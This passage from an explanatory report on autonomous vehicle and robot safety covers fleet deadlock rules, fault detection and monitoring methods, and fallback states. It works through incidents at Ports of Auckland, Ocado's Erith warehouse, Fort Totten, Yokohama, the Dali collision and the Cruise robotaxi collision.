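OpenRing has a rule for each problem. Before a vehicle moves, the coordinator follows the chain of full aisles ahead of it and refuses the move if it would close a ring. The coordinator also drops the planned order once a crossing has been held for 10 seconds for a late vehicle. Lin and colleagues tested three planning programs on eight floor layouts, and 80 of 126 runs deadlocked without OpenRing's rules, while none did with them. In a separate test, they switched off the planner after 200 seconds and the vehicles kept moving at 29 a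 minute, compared with 31 when the planner stayed on.

The safety check limits traffic, because an aisle that might become blocked can accept only as many vehicles at a time as it can hold. If an aisle holds two vehicles and takes 10 seconds to cross, it can carry at most 12 vehicles a minute. Only a riskier rule could allow more, such as one that lets vehicles enter a crossing before there is room for them on the far side.

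The difference in deadlocks is more convincing than OpenRing's small lead in throughput, because Lin and colleagues wrote their own version of the replanning method they compared it with. All the results come from simulations, the largest with 1,108 vehicles running at once. The method requires every stretch of aisle to have room for at least two vehicles. It still relies on one coordinator to apply the rules, which exposes the fleet to a common-cause failure. It guarantees progress only once stopped vehicles start moving again, so it cannot deal with a robot that never restarts.

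Amazon's fleet is much larger, with hundreds of thousands of robots across hundreds of warehouses. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes four types of AI model that learn how the company's robots move. Amazon intends to use them to forecast congestion and reroute robots before a jam forms. This could make deadlocks rarer, but forecasts can be wrong, so the fleet would still need a rule that prevents dangerous moves.

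### People in the robot area

When a robot breaks down, someone usually has to go in and remove it. Procedures vary, but typically a technician first asks the control room to close a zone. The coordinator routes other robots around the zone and stops those inside. A separate safety controller then cuts the power to their motors and unlocks the gate. This link, called an access interlock, prevents the robots from running while the gate is open. The technician also takes a key or fits a personal padlock so nobody can restart the zone too early. Closing a larger zone keeps moving robots further from the technician but blocks more traffic.

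The safety controller has to be separate from the traffic software because that software may itself fail. Ports of Auckland in New Zealand had such a failure in November 2020. The port was running 27 automated straddle carriers, tall machines of about 70 tonnes that carry containers between their legs. One of them went straight ahead instead of turning left, crossed a low concrete barrier and hit a container. A port spokesperson quoted in RNZ's *Automation flaw at Auckland port causes another setback* said its control system had become overloaded. The port stopped all 27 carriers while it investigated.

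Nobody was hurt. A geofence, a virtual boundary run by a different and more strictly tested system, was there to keep machines inside the automated area. But a geofence protects only people outside it, so a technician clearing a fault inside would have depended on the zone shutdown.

In March 2021, Auckland Council's *Ports of Auckland Independent Health and Safety Review* praised several of the project's safety controls but concluded that the port could not make a robust safety case for the machines. In June, another software fault caused a carrier to knock its container into a stack. According to Port Technology International's *Ports of Auckland suspends automated operations*, the port said the geofence had kept people safe but accepted that a repeat might put someone at risk. The port went back to manual operation and abandoned the project a year later.

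Haworth, Smith and Hendren (2023) report in *Lessons in Failure* that injuries requiring time off work at the port tripled between 2018 and 2021 and that three workers died during the project, although the automated carriers injured nobody. They argue that managers pressed drivers in the manual yard to work faster because the automated yard was slow and often out of service.

An international federation of transport unions commissioned the report, and the port's former chief executive and chair blame the project's failure on COVID and the workers' attitude. The timing also fits only partly, because the first death was in August 2018, almost two years before the automated carriers entered service, though construction for the project had already reduced the yard's capacity.

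The driver who died was making a U-turn when the carrier fell on its side. The manual carriers sounded an alarm when they took a corner fast enough to risk tipping over. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Ports of Auckland sentenced following 2018 fatality* describes the alarm rates before the death as alarmingly high and faults the port for not introducing safe procedures in response. None of these figures separates out injuries to people entering robot areas, so they cannot be used to judge how well access interlocks work.

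### The Erith warehouse fire

Collisions between robots can do far more damage than blockages. At the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, robots run on a grid of rails above stacks of storage bins. On 16 July 2021, three of them collided and started a fire.

London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records that the brigade was called at 12:42 p.m. and sent 15 fire engines and about 100 firefighters. Around 800 staff had left the building before the crews arrived, and no injuries were reported. The fire was deep inside the warehouse, and crews brought it under control at 2:17 the next morning.

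Although the fire lasted a long time, it damaged less than 1% of the grid, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). The company credits its fire protection measures, many of which it introduced after a review in 2019. Earlier that year, an electrical fault had started a fire that destroyed its warehouse in Andover.

The disruption was much greater than the damage. CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* reports that Erith handled up to 150,000 orders a week and that Ocado had to cancel thousands. Deliveries from the site resumed on 18 July, and the grid began filling orders again the following week, below its normal rate.

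Ocado's statement does not explain why the three robots collided. The cause could have been a planning error, a wrong position report or a mechanical fault, and each would need a different remedy. The company later told investors that it had upgraded to a new series of robots. According to InternetRetailing's *Ocado reports sales growth as it expands its infrastructure*, the upgrade would prevent another fire from the same cause.

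## How faults are detected, and how they stay hidden

Until a person or a sensor detects a fault, a control room can't send an engineer to the vehicle and a coordinator can't route others around it. On a crewed train, the driver may notice an odd noise, a smell or a jolt. A driverless train depends on detectors that engineers chose in advance, and every type of detector misses some faults. A latent fault, one that has shown no sign yet, can persist for months until a second fault or an unusual situation turns it into an accident.

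### Self-tests, watchdogs and voting

A self-test gives a part an input with a known correct output and checks the result. A computer may write patterns to its memory and read them back, or a train may apply its brakes in the depot and measure the pressure. A wrong result raises an alarm or keeps the vehicle from starting. The test checks only the parts it exercises, and only at the moment it runs, so it can miss a loose connector that fails only when the vehicle vibrates. Some tests, such as a full brake application, are impractical with passengers on board.

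A watchdog timer detects a computer that has frozen. It is a separate counter that the program must keep resetting. If the counter reaches zero, perhaps after a tenth of a second, the hardware restarts the computer or applies the brakes. The watchdog does not detect a program that produces wrong results but still resets the timer on schedule. Even a partly frozen program can keep resetting the timer if the reset instruction is in a routine that still works, so engineers often allow a reset only after every important task has finished. Radio links use the same principle. The vehicle sends a short message at regular intervals, and a long enough gap raises an alarm.

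Voting compares channels that do the same job at the same time. In a two-out-of-three system, three computers might each work out whether a train may proceed, and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. If one computer gives a different answer from the other two, the system raises an alarm about that computer.

With two channels, a single fault can cause a needless stop if either channel can stop the train, or prevent a necessary stop if both must agree. Adding the third channel and requiring a majority vote keeps a single fault from doing either. If the channels are as reliable as those in the earlier beta-factor example, the chance that two of the three fail independently in the same 10-hour interval is about 3 in 100 million, counting all three possible pairs.

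Voting misses any error that most channels share. Three copies of the UK's flight-planning program would all have picked the same wrong exit point in August 2023. Voting can also hide a fault, because the output stays correct after one channel fails. Unless the voter reports the disagreement, staff may run the system for months without realising that it has no spare channel.

### Plausibility checks

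A plausibility check compares measurements that physics or the layout of the system should keep consistent. A metro train can estimate its position by counting wheel turns and compare the estimate with the known position of a transponder on the track. If the wheels have slipped on wet rails, the two positions differ. The check raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a set tolerance, often only after the difference has lasted for a specified time.

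Comparing measurements from different equipment can catch errors that identical channels would share. It misses errors smaller than the tolerance and errors that affect both measurements in the same way. With only two sources, it cannot show which one is wrong. Designers must decide what happens when one of the measurements is missing, because a check that switches off in that case will fail together with the sensor it is meant to check.

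### Monitors for learned perception

Robotaxis recognise people and objects with AI models trained on examples, and these models can make mistakes even when all the equipment is working. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connected Dependability Cage* that nobody can specify pixel by pixel what a pedestrian looks like, so there is no complete specification to test the models against. Testing every situation in advance is also impractical. They cite an estimate that validating a function such as motorway driving could take more than 6.62 billion kilometres of test driving.

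Their design, from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, checks perception while the car drives. It works as follows:

1. Several different AI models process data from cameras, radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each model lists the objects it finds, with their type, position and orientation.
2. The software calculates a Safe Zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. It ignores objects outside the zone, since comparing everything would raise too many unimportant alarms.
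3. A Function Monitor compares the lists inside the zone. If they differ by more than the limits set in a hazard analysis, it raises a safety flag, and a voter excludes the model that disagrees with the majority.
4. An Anomaly Monitor searches the sensor data for anything unlike the models' training data. If it finds something, the car switches to a simpler program without AI, which groups lidar points into shapes and classifies them by size.
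5. If the car cannot resolve the problem, it can make an emergency stop and alert a person in a remote operations centre. The system also records the scene so that engineers can use it to retrain the models.

The Anomaly Monitor uses neural networks such as autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an anomaly. The monitor is a learned model too, so it can make its own mistakes.

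Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they stuck a poster of a car on a box and placed the box in the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model found only scattered points and gave them no label. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the Function Monitor raised a flag and the car made an emergency stop.

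In the other test, a person lay in the car's path. The training data had not included pedestrians in that position, so the Anomaly Monitor raised a flag and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the model with the recorded scene, it recognised the person as a pedestrian and the monitor no longer raised a flag. The ordinary driving software then had to avoid the person.

These tests show that the monitors can work, but not how often they do. Aslam and colleagues call the evaluation qualitative and give no rates of missed faults or false alarms. They also did not test the switch to the simpler program. The car had only two perception models, so when they disagreed, a majority vote could not identify which was wrong. The retraining result is weak evidence because the model was tested on much the same scene it had just learned. If all the models overlook an object, their lists agree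 and the Function Monitor has no disagreement to detect.

Earlier versions monitored the whole driving system. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) reports a successful evaluation of the part that checks for correct behaviour, using a prototype motorway pilot and data from German roads. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes a version that could switch a vehicle to remote driving or an emergency stop but had no monitor for unfamiliar scenes. The complete design has therefore not yet been tested on public roads.

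### How long a latent fault stays hidden

If only a periodic test can reveal a fault, the time between tests largely determines how long it stays hidden. Suppose a single channel has a failure rate of λ per hour, and staff test it every T hours and immediately repair any fault they find. Just after a test, the probability that the channel has failed is zero. It then rises almost in a straight line to about λT just before the next test. The mathematics site MathPages describes the resulting graph as a sawtooth, whose average is half its peak:

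average unavailability ≈ λT / 2

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also describe this average as the fraction of the test interval during which the safety function is unavailable. If λ is 0.00001 per hour, testing every 1,000 hours gives an average unavailability of 0.005, while testing every 10 hours gives 0.00005. The formula works only while λT is small.

A pair of channels that back each other up is unavailable only when both have failed. If staff test them at the same time, the probability of a double failure rises to (λT)² just before the test and averages (λT)² / 3. Squaring the single-channel average gives (λT)² / 4, which is too low because the two channels' failure probabilities peak together. Testing one channel halfway between the other's tests reduces the average to 5(λT)² / 24 with no extra work.

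A test may also miss some kinds of fault. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) calls the failures left by an incomplete test "residual" and counts them separately. If the 10-hour test misses 10% of faults, and these remain until an overhaul at 40,000 hours, they alone contribute 0.000001 × 40,000 / 2 = 0.02. The table compares these arrangements for a system in continuous use.

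| Arrangement, with λ = 0.00001 per hour | Average unavailability | Time out of action per year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, full test every 1,000 hours | 0.005 | 44 hours |
| One channel, full test every 10 hours | 0.00005 | 26 minutes |
| One channel, 10-hour test that misses 10% of faults | 0.02 | 176 hours |
| Two channels, both tested every 1,000 hours at the same time | 0.000033 | 18 minutes |
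| Two channels, each tested every 1,000 hours, half an interval apart | 0.000021 | 11 minutes |

The incomplete test leaves the channel out of action about 400 times as long as the full test at the same interval, and longer even than a full test every 1,000 hours. Finding out what a test misses can therefore help more than running it more often. The table's figures for two channels assume that the channels fail independently. If 5% of failures disable both channels at once, those failures add 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025, which is several times the figures given.

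### Why most alarms can be false

Detectors that run continuously avoid the long wait between tests, but they have more opportunities to raise false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs once every 100,000 hours, and a detector catches 99% of these faults but raises a false alarm once every 1,000 hours. Over 100,000 hours, it will raise about 100 false alarms and one real one.

A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each run 10 hours a day would have 10 false alarms a day and one real fault every 10 days. If every alarm stopped a vehicle, there would be about 100 needless stops for each justified one. Catching 100% of faults instead of 99% would hardly change this ratio. False alarms would have to be 100 times rarer for half of all alarms to be real.

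One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only if the abnormal reading persists, but even a short delay matters because a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in half a second. Another way is to require two detectors to register the same fault. If each independently catches 99% of faults, both will catch about 98%, with far fewer false alarms. Operators can also class frequent alarms as minor and let the software clear them. This reduces work in the control room, where people tend to ignore alarms that are usually false, but the software can also clear a real warning.

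### The Fort Totten collision, 22 June 2009

Washington's metro had classed a large group of alarms as minor before one of its trains ran into another near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and emergency services took 52 people to hospital. Both trains had operators, but the signalling system was responsible for keeping them apart, as it is on a driverless line. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), traces the crash to a faulty track circuit.

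A track circuit detects whether a train is on a stretch of line. A transmitter sends a signal into the rails at one end, and a receiver picks it up at the other. As long as the signal arrives, a relay stays energised and the system treats the stretch as vacant. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay drops and the stretch shows as occupied. The design is fail-safe against many faults, because a cut cable or a dead transmitter also stops the signal and makes empty track appear occupied.

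At Fort Totten, an amplifier in the transmitter produced unwanted pulses, a fault called parasitic oscillation. The pulses reached the receiver through the metal equipment racks instead of the rails. They resembled the proper signal closely enough to keep the relay energised, so that stretch of track showed as vacant even with a train on it.

The fault began to prevent train detection on 17 June, after a crew replaced one of the devices that connect the circuit to the rails. The crew had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make the relay respond. In later tests, the pulses prevented detection at 55% but not at 30% or 60%. The circuit also began to flicker between vacant and occupied. The crew leader said that, at three places, the circuit detected a test shunt, which connects the rails as a train's wheels do. The crew then watched two trains pass and reported no problem with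 detection, although recorded data show that the circuit did not detect the first.

Other technicians ran a routine test the same day, with a shunt near the transmitter, and the circuit passed. Investigators later found that the circuit detected a shunt there but not in the middle of the stretch. Maintenance staff had opened a work order for the flickering, but nobody acted on it before the accident.

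For five days, the signalling system detected almost no trains on this 225-metre stretch. An undetected train received no speed command, so its permitted speed fell to zero, but most trains coasted onto the next stretch and were detected again. On 22 June, a train entered more slowly because of congestion ahead and came to rest entirely within the faulty stretch. The system then sent the train behind a command to accelerate to 55 mph. Its operator applied the emergency brake, but a curve and fencing had hidden the stopped train until it was too late to avoid a collision.

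The control centre's software checked whether neighbouring track circuits gave a consistent picture. Each week, across the network, it raised about 5,000 alarms for track that appeared occupied without a train and 3,000 for track that appeared vacant with a train on it, an average of one alarm every 76 seconds. About 100 of the network's 3,000 circuits caused most of them. The metro classed these alarms as minor, so the software deleted each message after 60 seconds if nobody responded. Flickering circuits also made more than 1,000 nonexistent trains a week appear on the controllers' screens. To remove them, the software erased any train that no circuit had detected for 30 seconds, and raised no alarm when it did so.

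The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not reasonably have foreseen the collision. Unlike the false alarms in the earlier example, many of these alarms correctly identified a faulty circuit. But the metro kept running with many faulty circuits, and the alarms did not distinguish minor faults from those that could hide a stationary train.

The metro already had better ways to find such a circuit. In 2005, a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect trains, and two operators braked to a stop about 50 feet and 20 feet short of them. Stored data later showed that this circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988. Engineers afterward introduced a test that placed a shunt in the middle of a circuit's stretch of track, but none of the technicians interviewed after the Fort Totten collision knew about it. The NTSB found that this test would have revealed the fault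 at Fort Totten.

The engineers also wrote a program to search stored data for trains that seemed to leave one stretch of track less than three seconds after reaching the next, too fast even for a four-car train. They recommended running it once a month, but a manager found no record that anyone had. A monthly search could easily have missed a fault that lasted only five days. After the accident, engineers ran an improved version twice a day.

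### The Yokohama reversal, 1 June 2019

Ten years later, a driverless train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line was due to leave the Shin-Sugita terminus at 8:15 p.m. but ran backwards for about 25 metres and hit the buffer at 25 km/h. Of the 25 passengers, 17 were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) attributes the reversal to a broken wire and a memory function in the motor controllers. The controllers received the direction of travel through two wires. Voltage on the F wire meant outbound, and voltage on the R wire meant inbound. If neither had voltage, the controllers kept the previous direction. The F wire had probably touched a steel edge inside the front car since the train was built in 2013. Vibration gradually wore through the insulation, and the wire short-circuited and broke. The accident then developed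 over three trips:

1. The wire broke on an outbound trip that had left Shin-Sugita at 7:15 p.m. Neither wire now had voltage, but the controllers remembered "outbound" and the train continued normally.
2. On the return trip, the intact R wire received voltage and the controllers correctly switched to inbound.
3. At Shin-Sugita, the system commanded outbound again. Neither wire had voltage, so the controllers kept "inbound". A separate wire delivered the command to apply power, and the train drove into the buffer.

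The fault was hidden for less than an hour, and several safeguards failed to reveal it. The ground equipment checked whether the train had accepted the new direction, but the train's reply came from another pair of wires, which selected the driving desk and were still intact. The control system therefore received a false confirmation. Similarly, signallers on the Cambrian line in Wales in 2017 saw speed restrictions on their screens that trains had not received.

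Yokohama's designers originally intended the reply to come from the F and R wires. They changed this because a train that overshoots a platform has to creep backwards, and its reply would then not match the direction commanded from the ground. The change prevented false errors but removed a check that would probably have caught the broken wire.

The onboard detector for reverse running could not work without a direction signal from the same F and R wires. The short circuit sent about 65 amps through the 15-amp circuit breaker, but for only 0.27 seconds, too briefly to trip it. The protection against overrunning the platform relied on an antenna at the far end of the train, which reached the protected section only after the collision. Inspectors had recorded the wiring as good 11 days earlier, but a bundle of cables hid the worn place.

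Six other Japanese operators of driverless trains compare the direction from several sources and do not let the train move if the sources differ. The Japan Transport Safety Board also notes that ordinary trains generally need a direction signal before the motors receive a command to apply power, which makes a remembered direction much less dangerous. The train's manufacturer thought the remembered direction was used only for braking, while the supplier of the motor controllers assumed another circuit would check the direction before the train applied power. The train's operator has since changed the software so that the motors need a direction signal and the emergency brake applies if the train moves without one.

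## How a failing vehicle reaches a safe state

A vehicle with a serious fault needs to reach a safe state, often within seconds and before anyone in a control room can help. The difficulty depends mainly on what happens when its motors stop.

| Vehicle | If the motors lose power | Usual safe state | What must keep working until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro train | It rolls until the brakes stop it. | Stopped on the line or at a platform | Very little, because the brakes apply themselves when they lose air or power |
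| Car | It rolls and can still steer and brake if those systems have their own power. | Stopped at the roadside | Brakes, steering and enough sensors to find a free place |
| Ship | It slows gradually, then drifts. | Holding position or at anchor | Electrical power, steering, and either propulsion or the anchor |
| Drone with rotors | It falls. | On the ground in a clear area | Enough motors, the battery, the flight computer and a position signal |

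The last column largely determines whether a design can be fail-safe, as on a train, or has to be fail-operational, as on a drone or ship. A car is in between because it needs backup brakes, steering and sensing, but only for the seconds or minutes it takes to reach a good stopping place.

Many driverless metros let a train continue to the next station after an onboard alarm, because passengers can escape a burning train more easily there than in a tunnel. A drone can carry a parachute that opens when the power fails, though the wind then determines where it lands.

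### From fault to standstill on the road

A driverless car typically goes through five steps:

1. The software detects a fault or finds that the car is reaching the edge of its operational design domain.
2. It checks what the car can still do, such as whether the steering and the rear-facing sensors work.
3. It selects a manoeuvre: stop in the lane, pull over, or leave the road at an exit or car park.
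4. The car comes to a standstill and switches on its hazard lights.
5. It calls the remote operations centre.

*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for bringing a vehicle to a safe state, including a failed power supply, a long break in the radio link, sudden ice and violent passengers. The cause limits the choice of manoeuvre. Stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes. Pulling over also requires steering and a view to the side and rear, and leaving the road may require almost the whole driving system to work for several minutes. A badly damaged car may therefore have to stop in its lane, the most dangerous place, while a car with a minor fault can reach a safer one.

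The main danger of stopping in the lane is being hit from behind. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 12 metres. Another car is following one second behind, a gap of 14 metres. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the second car needs 37 metres to stop but has only 26. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulations of a vehicle that brakes in a straight line after losing its remote link. A rear-end collision was highly likely even when the vehicle braked no harder than a human driver would.

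Kröger and Brettin consider stopping in a motorway lane more dangerous than stopping in an urban one because passing traffic is much faster. Stopping on a hard shoulder usually carries the least risk, but even that risk may be too high. The term for a safe state in road transport, "minimal risk condition", can therefore mislead. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the J3016 standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk may be high. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive where its only available stop would be unacceptable.

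### Limiting remote driving to places with a safe stop

Brettin and colleagues apply the same principle to remote operation. A car may request help at roadworks because its software cannot handle them. A remote driver can steer it through, but if the link drops halfway, the car has to stop by itself in a place its software was not designed for. It might hit a worker or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

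One proposal would allow remote driving and remote assistance only where the vehicle can reach a safe state without the remote connection. A separate onboard system, built only for this purpose, would perform the stop, and remote operation would be limited to conditions that system could handle. If it could not recognise road workers, for example, a remote driver could not take the car through roadworks. As the car approached those limits, it would either return to automated driving or stop while the system could still stop it safely.

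The main advantage is that the operator no longer has to prove that the mobile network is reliable, which would be almost impossible because coverage depends on masts and network traffic outside the operator's control. Other researchers have proposed choosing routes with good coverage, or keeping a clear corridor ahead long enough for the car to brake in. These methods reduce the danger, but choosing a route with good coverage does not settle what the car should do if the link fails, and a clear corridor ahead does not protect the car from traffic behind.

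The proposal also makes remote driving less appealing, since a person could no longer drive the car everywhere that its software cannot. The stopping system would have to understand many of the scenes that the ordinary software could not handle, although its task would be much shorter. Brettin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a worked example but do not test it on a vehicle, so it is unclear how many roads would remain open to remote driving. Their separate system also conflicts with ISO 23793-1, an international standard that treats the stopping manoeuvre as a function of the main driving system. The rule deals with a lost link, while a slow link mainly affects how well the operator can drive.

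### Lost-link procedures in drones

A drone that loses its link cannot wait in the air for long, so its operator programs a response before take-off. If the regular signals from the ground stop for a set time, often a few seconds, the flight computer starts this response, which may include the following:

- continuing along the planned route, in case the gap is short
- hovering or circling while the radio tries to reconnect
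- climbing above obstacles and returning to the launch point or another chosen site
- landing immediately, or stopping the motors and opening a parachute if the drone is about to leave its permitted area.

Many drones combine these, for example by hovering for 30 seconds, climbing, flying home and landing. A fixed procedure also makes the flight predictable, so air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft away. In the United States, larger remotely piloted aircraft can transmit the code 7400 to tell controllers that they have lost their link.

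The programmed response may no longer suit the conditions by the time the link fails. A new crane may stand higher than the return altitude, or the wind may have changed how much energy the return trip needs. Suppose a drone with an airspeed of 15 m/s has a tailwind of 5 m/s. It covers 6 km in 5 minutes, but the return trip against the same wind takes 10. If the battery has only as much energy left as the outbound trip used, the drone will run out of power about halfway home.

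A drone also needs a position signal to return. If interference blocks both the radio link and satellite navigation, the drone may have to descend wherever it is. A network outage could also send a whole fleet back to the same landing site at once, so the operator needs to assign different sites or stagger the return heights.

### Fallback states at sea

In open water, ships have more time than drones to reach a safe state, but near the coast they often have less room. The International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* therefore bases its rules on an operational envelope, a description of what the whole ship can do and under what conditions.

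| Term | Meaning in the code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded state | A deviation from normal operation that could lead to a fallback state | One of two radars fails, but the ship can continue within its envelope. |
| Fallback state | A predefined state that the ship enters when it cannot stay within its envelope | The ship holds its position with its thrusters. |
| Fallback response | The actions for entering, safely staying in and recovering from a fallback state | The ship slows down, alerts its operators, holds position and later resumes its voyage. |
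| Unsafe state | Operation outside the envelope without being in a fallback state, or beyond the ship's capabilities, in a way that could directly cause an accident | The ship drifts without power towards rocks. |

Designers have to define each fallback response in advance and make it testable. The response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment, and the fallback state should not create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. It should also be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state.

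Meeting these demands requires fail-operational equipment. The ship needs enough electrical power to maintain the fallback state, machinery that can cope with a lost link, and an anchor that works automatically or by remote command. If the ship can no longer stay in a fallback state, its operators turn to contingency plans. The code does not prescribe a particular manoeuvre, which is sensible because drifting may be harmless for hours in mid-ocean but dangerous within minutes in a channel.

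### The *Dali*, 26 March 2024

The container ship *Dali*, a conventional ship with 21 crew members and two pilots on board, lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore at night. About four minutes later, it struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed and six highway workers died.

The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traces the first power loss to a loose signal wire. A label sleeve had kept the wire from going fully into its terminal. When the connection failed, a circuit breaker opened and cut power to the low-voltage network, which supplied the steering pumps and the main engine's cooling pumps. The ship was then travelling at 8.9 knots, about 975 metres from the bridge, a little more than three times its length.

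| Minutes and seconds after the power loss | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:08 | The main engine shuts down. It does not restart before the collision. |
| 0:58 | An electrician closes the breakers by hand, and two steering pumps regain power. |
| 0:59 | The senior pilot phones a dispatcher to have the bridge closed. |
| 1:10 | The emergency generator begins supplying power. |
| 1:38 | The pilot calls for tugs. |
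| 2:02 | The pilot orders the crew to drop the anchor. |
| 2:04 | The ship loses power again. |
| 2:36 | The electrician restores low-voltage power. |
| 3:21 | Police stop traffic at both ends of the bridge. |
| 3:42 | A crew member reports that he has released the anchor. |
| 4:09 | The ship hits a bridge pier at 6.4 knots. |

None of the available measures could stop or turn the ship in time. The rudder worked poorly without water flowing from the propeller. The bow thruster had shut down, and would have been ineffective above 5 knots anyway. The tug that responded was 3.5 nautical miles away and needed 16 minutes to arrive. Even dropping the anchor immediately would probably have made little difference. The NTSB concluded that the crew and pilots acted promptly, but that the loss of propulsion so close to the bridge made their actions ineffective. Stopping traffic saved lives, although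 nobody warned the workers on the bridge.

Several design and operating choices made recovery harder. The main engine shut down automatically when its cooling-water pressure fell. This protected the engine, but the NTSB found that it endangered the ship. The crew had also set the transformer breakers to manual. In automatic mode, the breakers would have restored power in about 10 seconds instead of 58, though this would not have prevented either blackout. The second blackout occurred because the crew was using a maintenance pump to supply fuel to the generators, and that pump had no backup and did not restart after the first blackout.

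These weaknesses would matter more on a crewless ship, with no one aboard to close a breaker or restart a pump. In a narrow channel, an escort tug can provide a backup that does not depend on the ship's electrical system.

### The Cruise collision, 2 October 2023

A car can stop much faster than a ship, but moving it again may be dangerous. In San Francisco, a robotaxi stopped less than two seconds after hitting a pedestrian, then started to pull over with the woman underneath. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and had no one on board. Koopman reconstructed the events from reports by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent:

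1. The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side at a green light. A woman entered the crosswalk ahead against the pedestrian signal and crossed the robotaxi's lane. The software predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane.
2. Oncoming traffic blocked her path and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her towards the robotaxi. Its driver fled.
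3. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Immediate braking would have avoided the collision, but the software sent the braking command about half a second later. The car hit her at 18.6 mph and a front wheel ran over her.
4. The car stopped, but a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.
5. Her legs caused a wheel to slip. The software registered a problem with the car's motion and brought it to a stop. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

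The woman survived with serious injuries. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent identified three technical errors. The software failed to detect where she was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. It registered a side impact, so the car began to pull over instead of staying still. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person's.

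The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan also provided an earlier warning, because they were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider that the two might hit each other. Exponent found no hardware or software failure; the car was working as designed, but its design could not handle the situation.

Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for their assessment. He also found no sign that Cruise or its contractors contacted emergency services, although a bystander called them within two minutes.

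The disclosure dispute began the next day, when Cruise met regulators. By then, more than 100 employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging. Cruise played or tried to play the full video, but transmission problems kept some officials from seeing the pull-over. Staff did not describe the pull-over aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, also left it out.

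Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. However, Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report says almost nothing about the two companies' dealings with each other. The conclusion looked weaker in November 2024, when Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a $500,000 payment under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions. Claims Journal (2024) gives the agreement's term as three years.

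California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA says the defect could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay still. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

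### When stopping is the safer default

The Cruise collision supports the view that a vehicle should stop and stay still when it is unclear whether moving is safe. Stopping requires few working parts, prevents the vehicle from causing further harm by moving, and gives a remote operator time to look at the scene. Pulling over depends on perception software that may have just failed.

A stopped vehicle can also endanger people. Some of the cars that stalled in Wuhan in 2026 stood on a ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Before the October collision, San Francisco officials had clashed with Cruise over cars that blocked streets and interfered with emergency crews. Koopman suggests that criticism of these incidents may have encouraged the company to make its cars clear the road quickly. A car that delays an ambulance can contribute to a death elsewhere that the operator's collision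 figures do not include.

Kröger and Brettin cite researchers who judge stops by how often they occur, how dangerous the position is and how quickly someone resolves them. If 1,000 cars each block a lane once a week for 20 minutes, they cause 333 hours of obstruction a week. Cutting each stop to 5 minutes would reduce the obstruction as much as preventing three-quarters of the stops.

Stopping and staying still is the better default after a collision, or whenever the software has lost track of a person close to the car. If there has been no collision and the sensors still work, a car on a motorway should usually try to reach the shoulder. A collision in a motorway lane is the hardest case, because moving could injure someone under the car, while staying could cause another crash. The outcome may then depend on how quickly a remote operator can connect and understand the scene.

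## What a remote operator can see, decide and do

A vehicle that has reached a safe state often needs a person's help to leave that state. How much a remote operator can do depends on which parts of the driving the company has left to the vehicle.

| Arrangement | Who perceives the scene | Who decides | Who steers and brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
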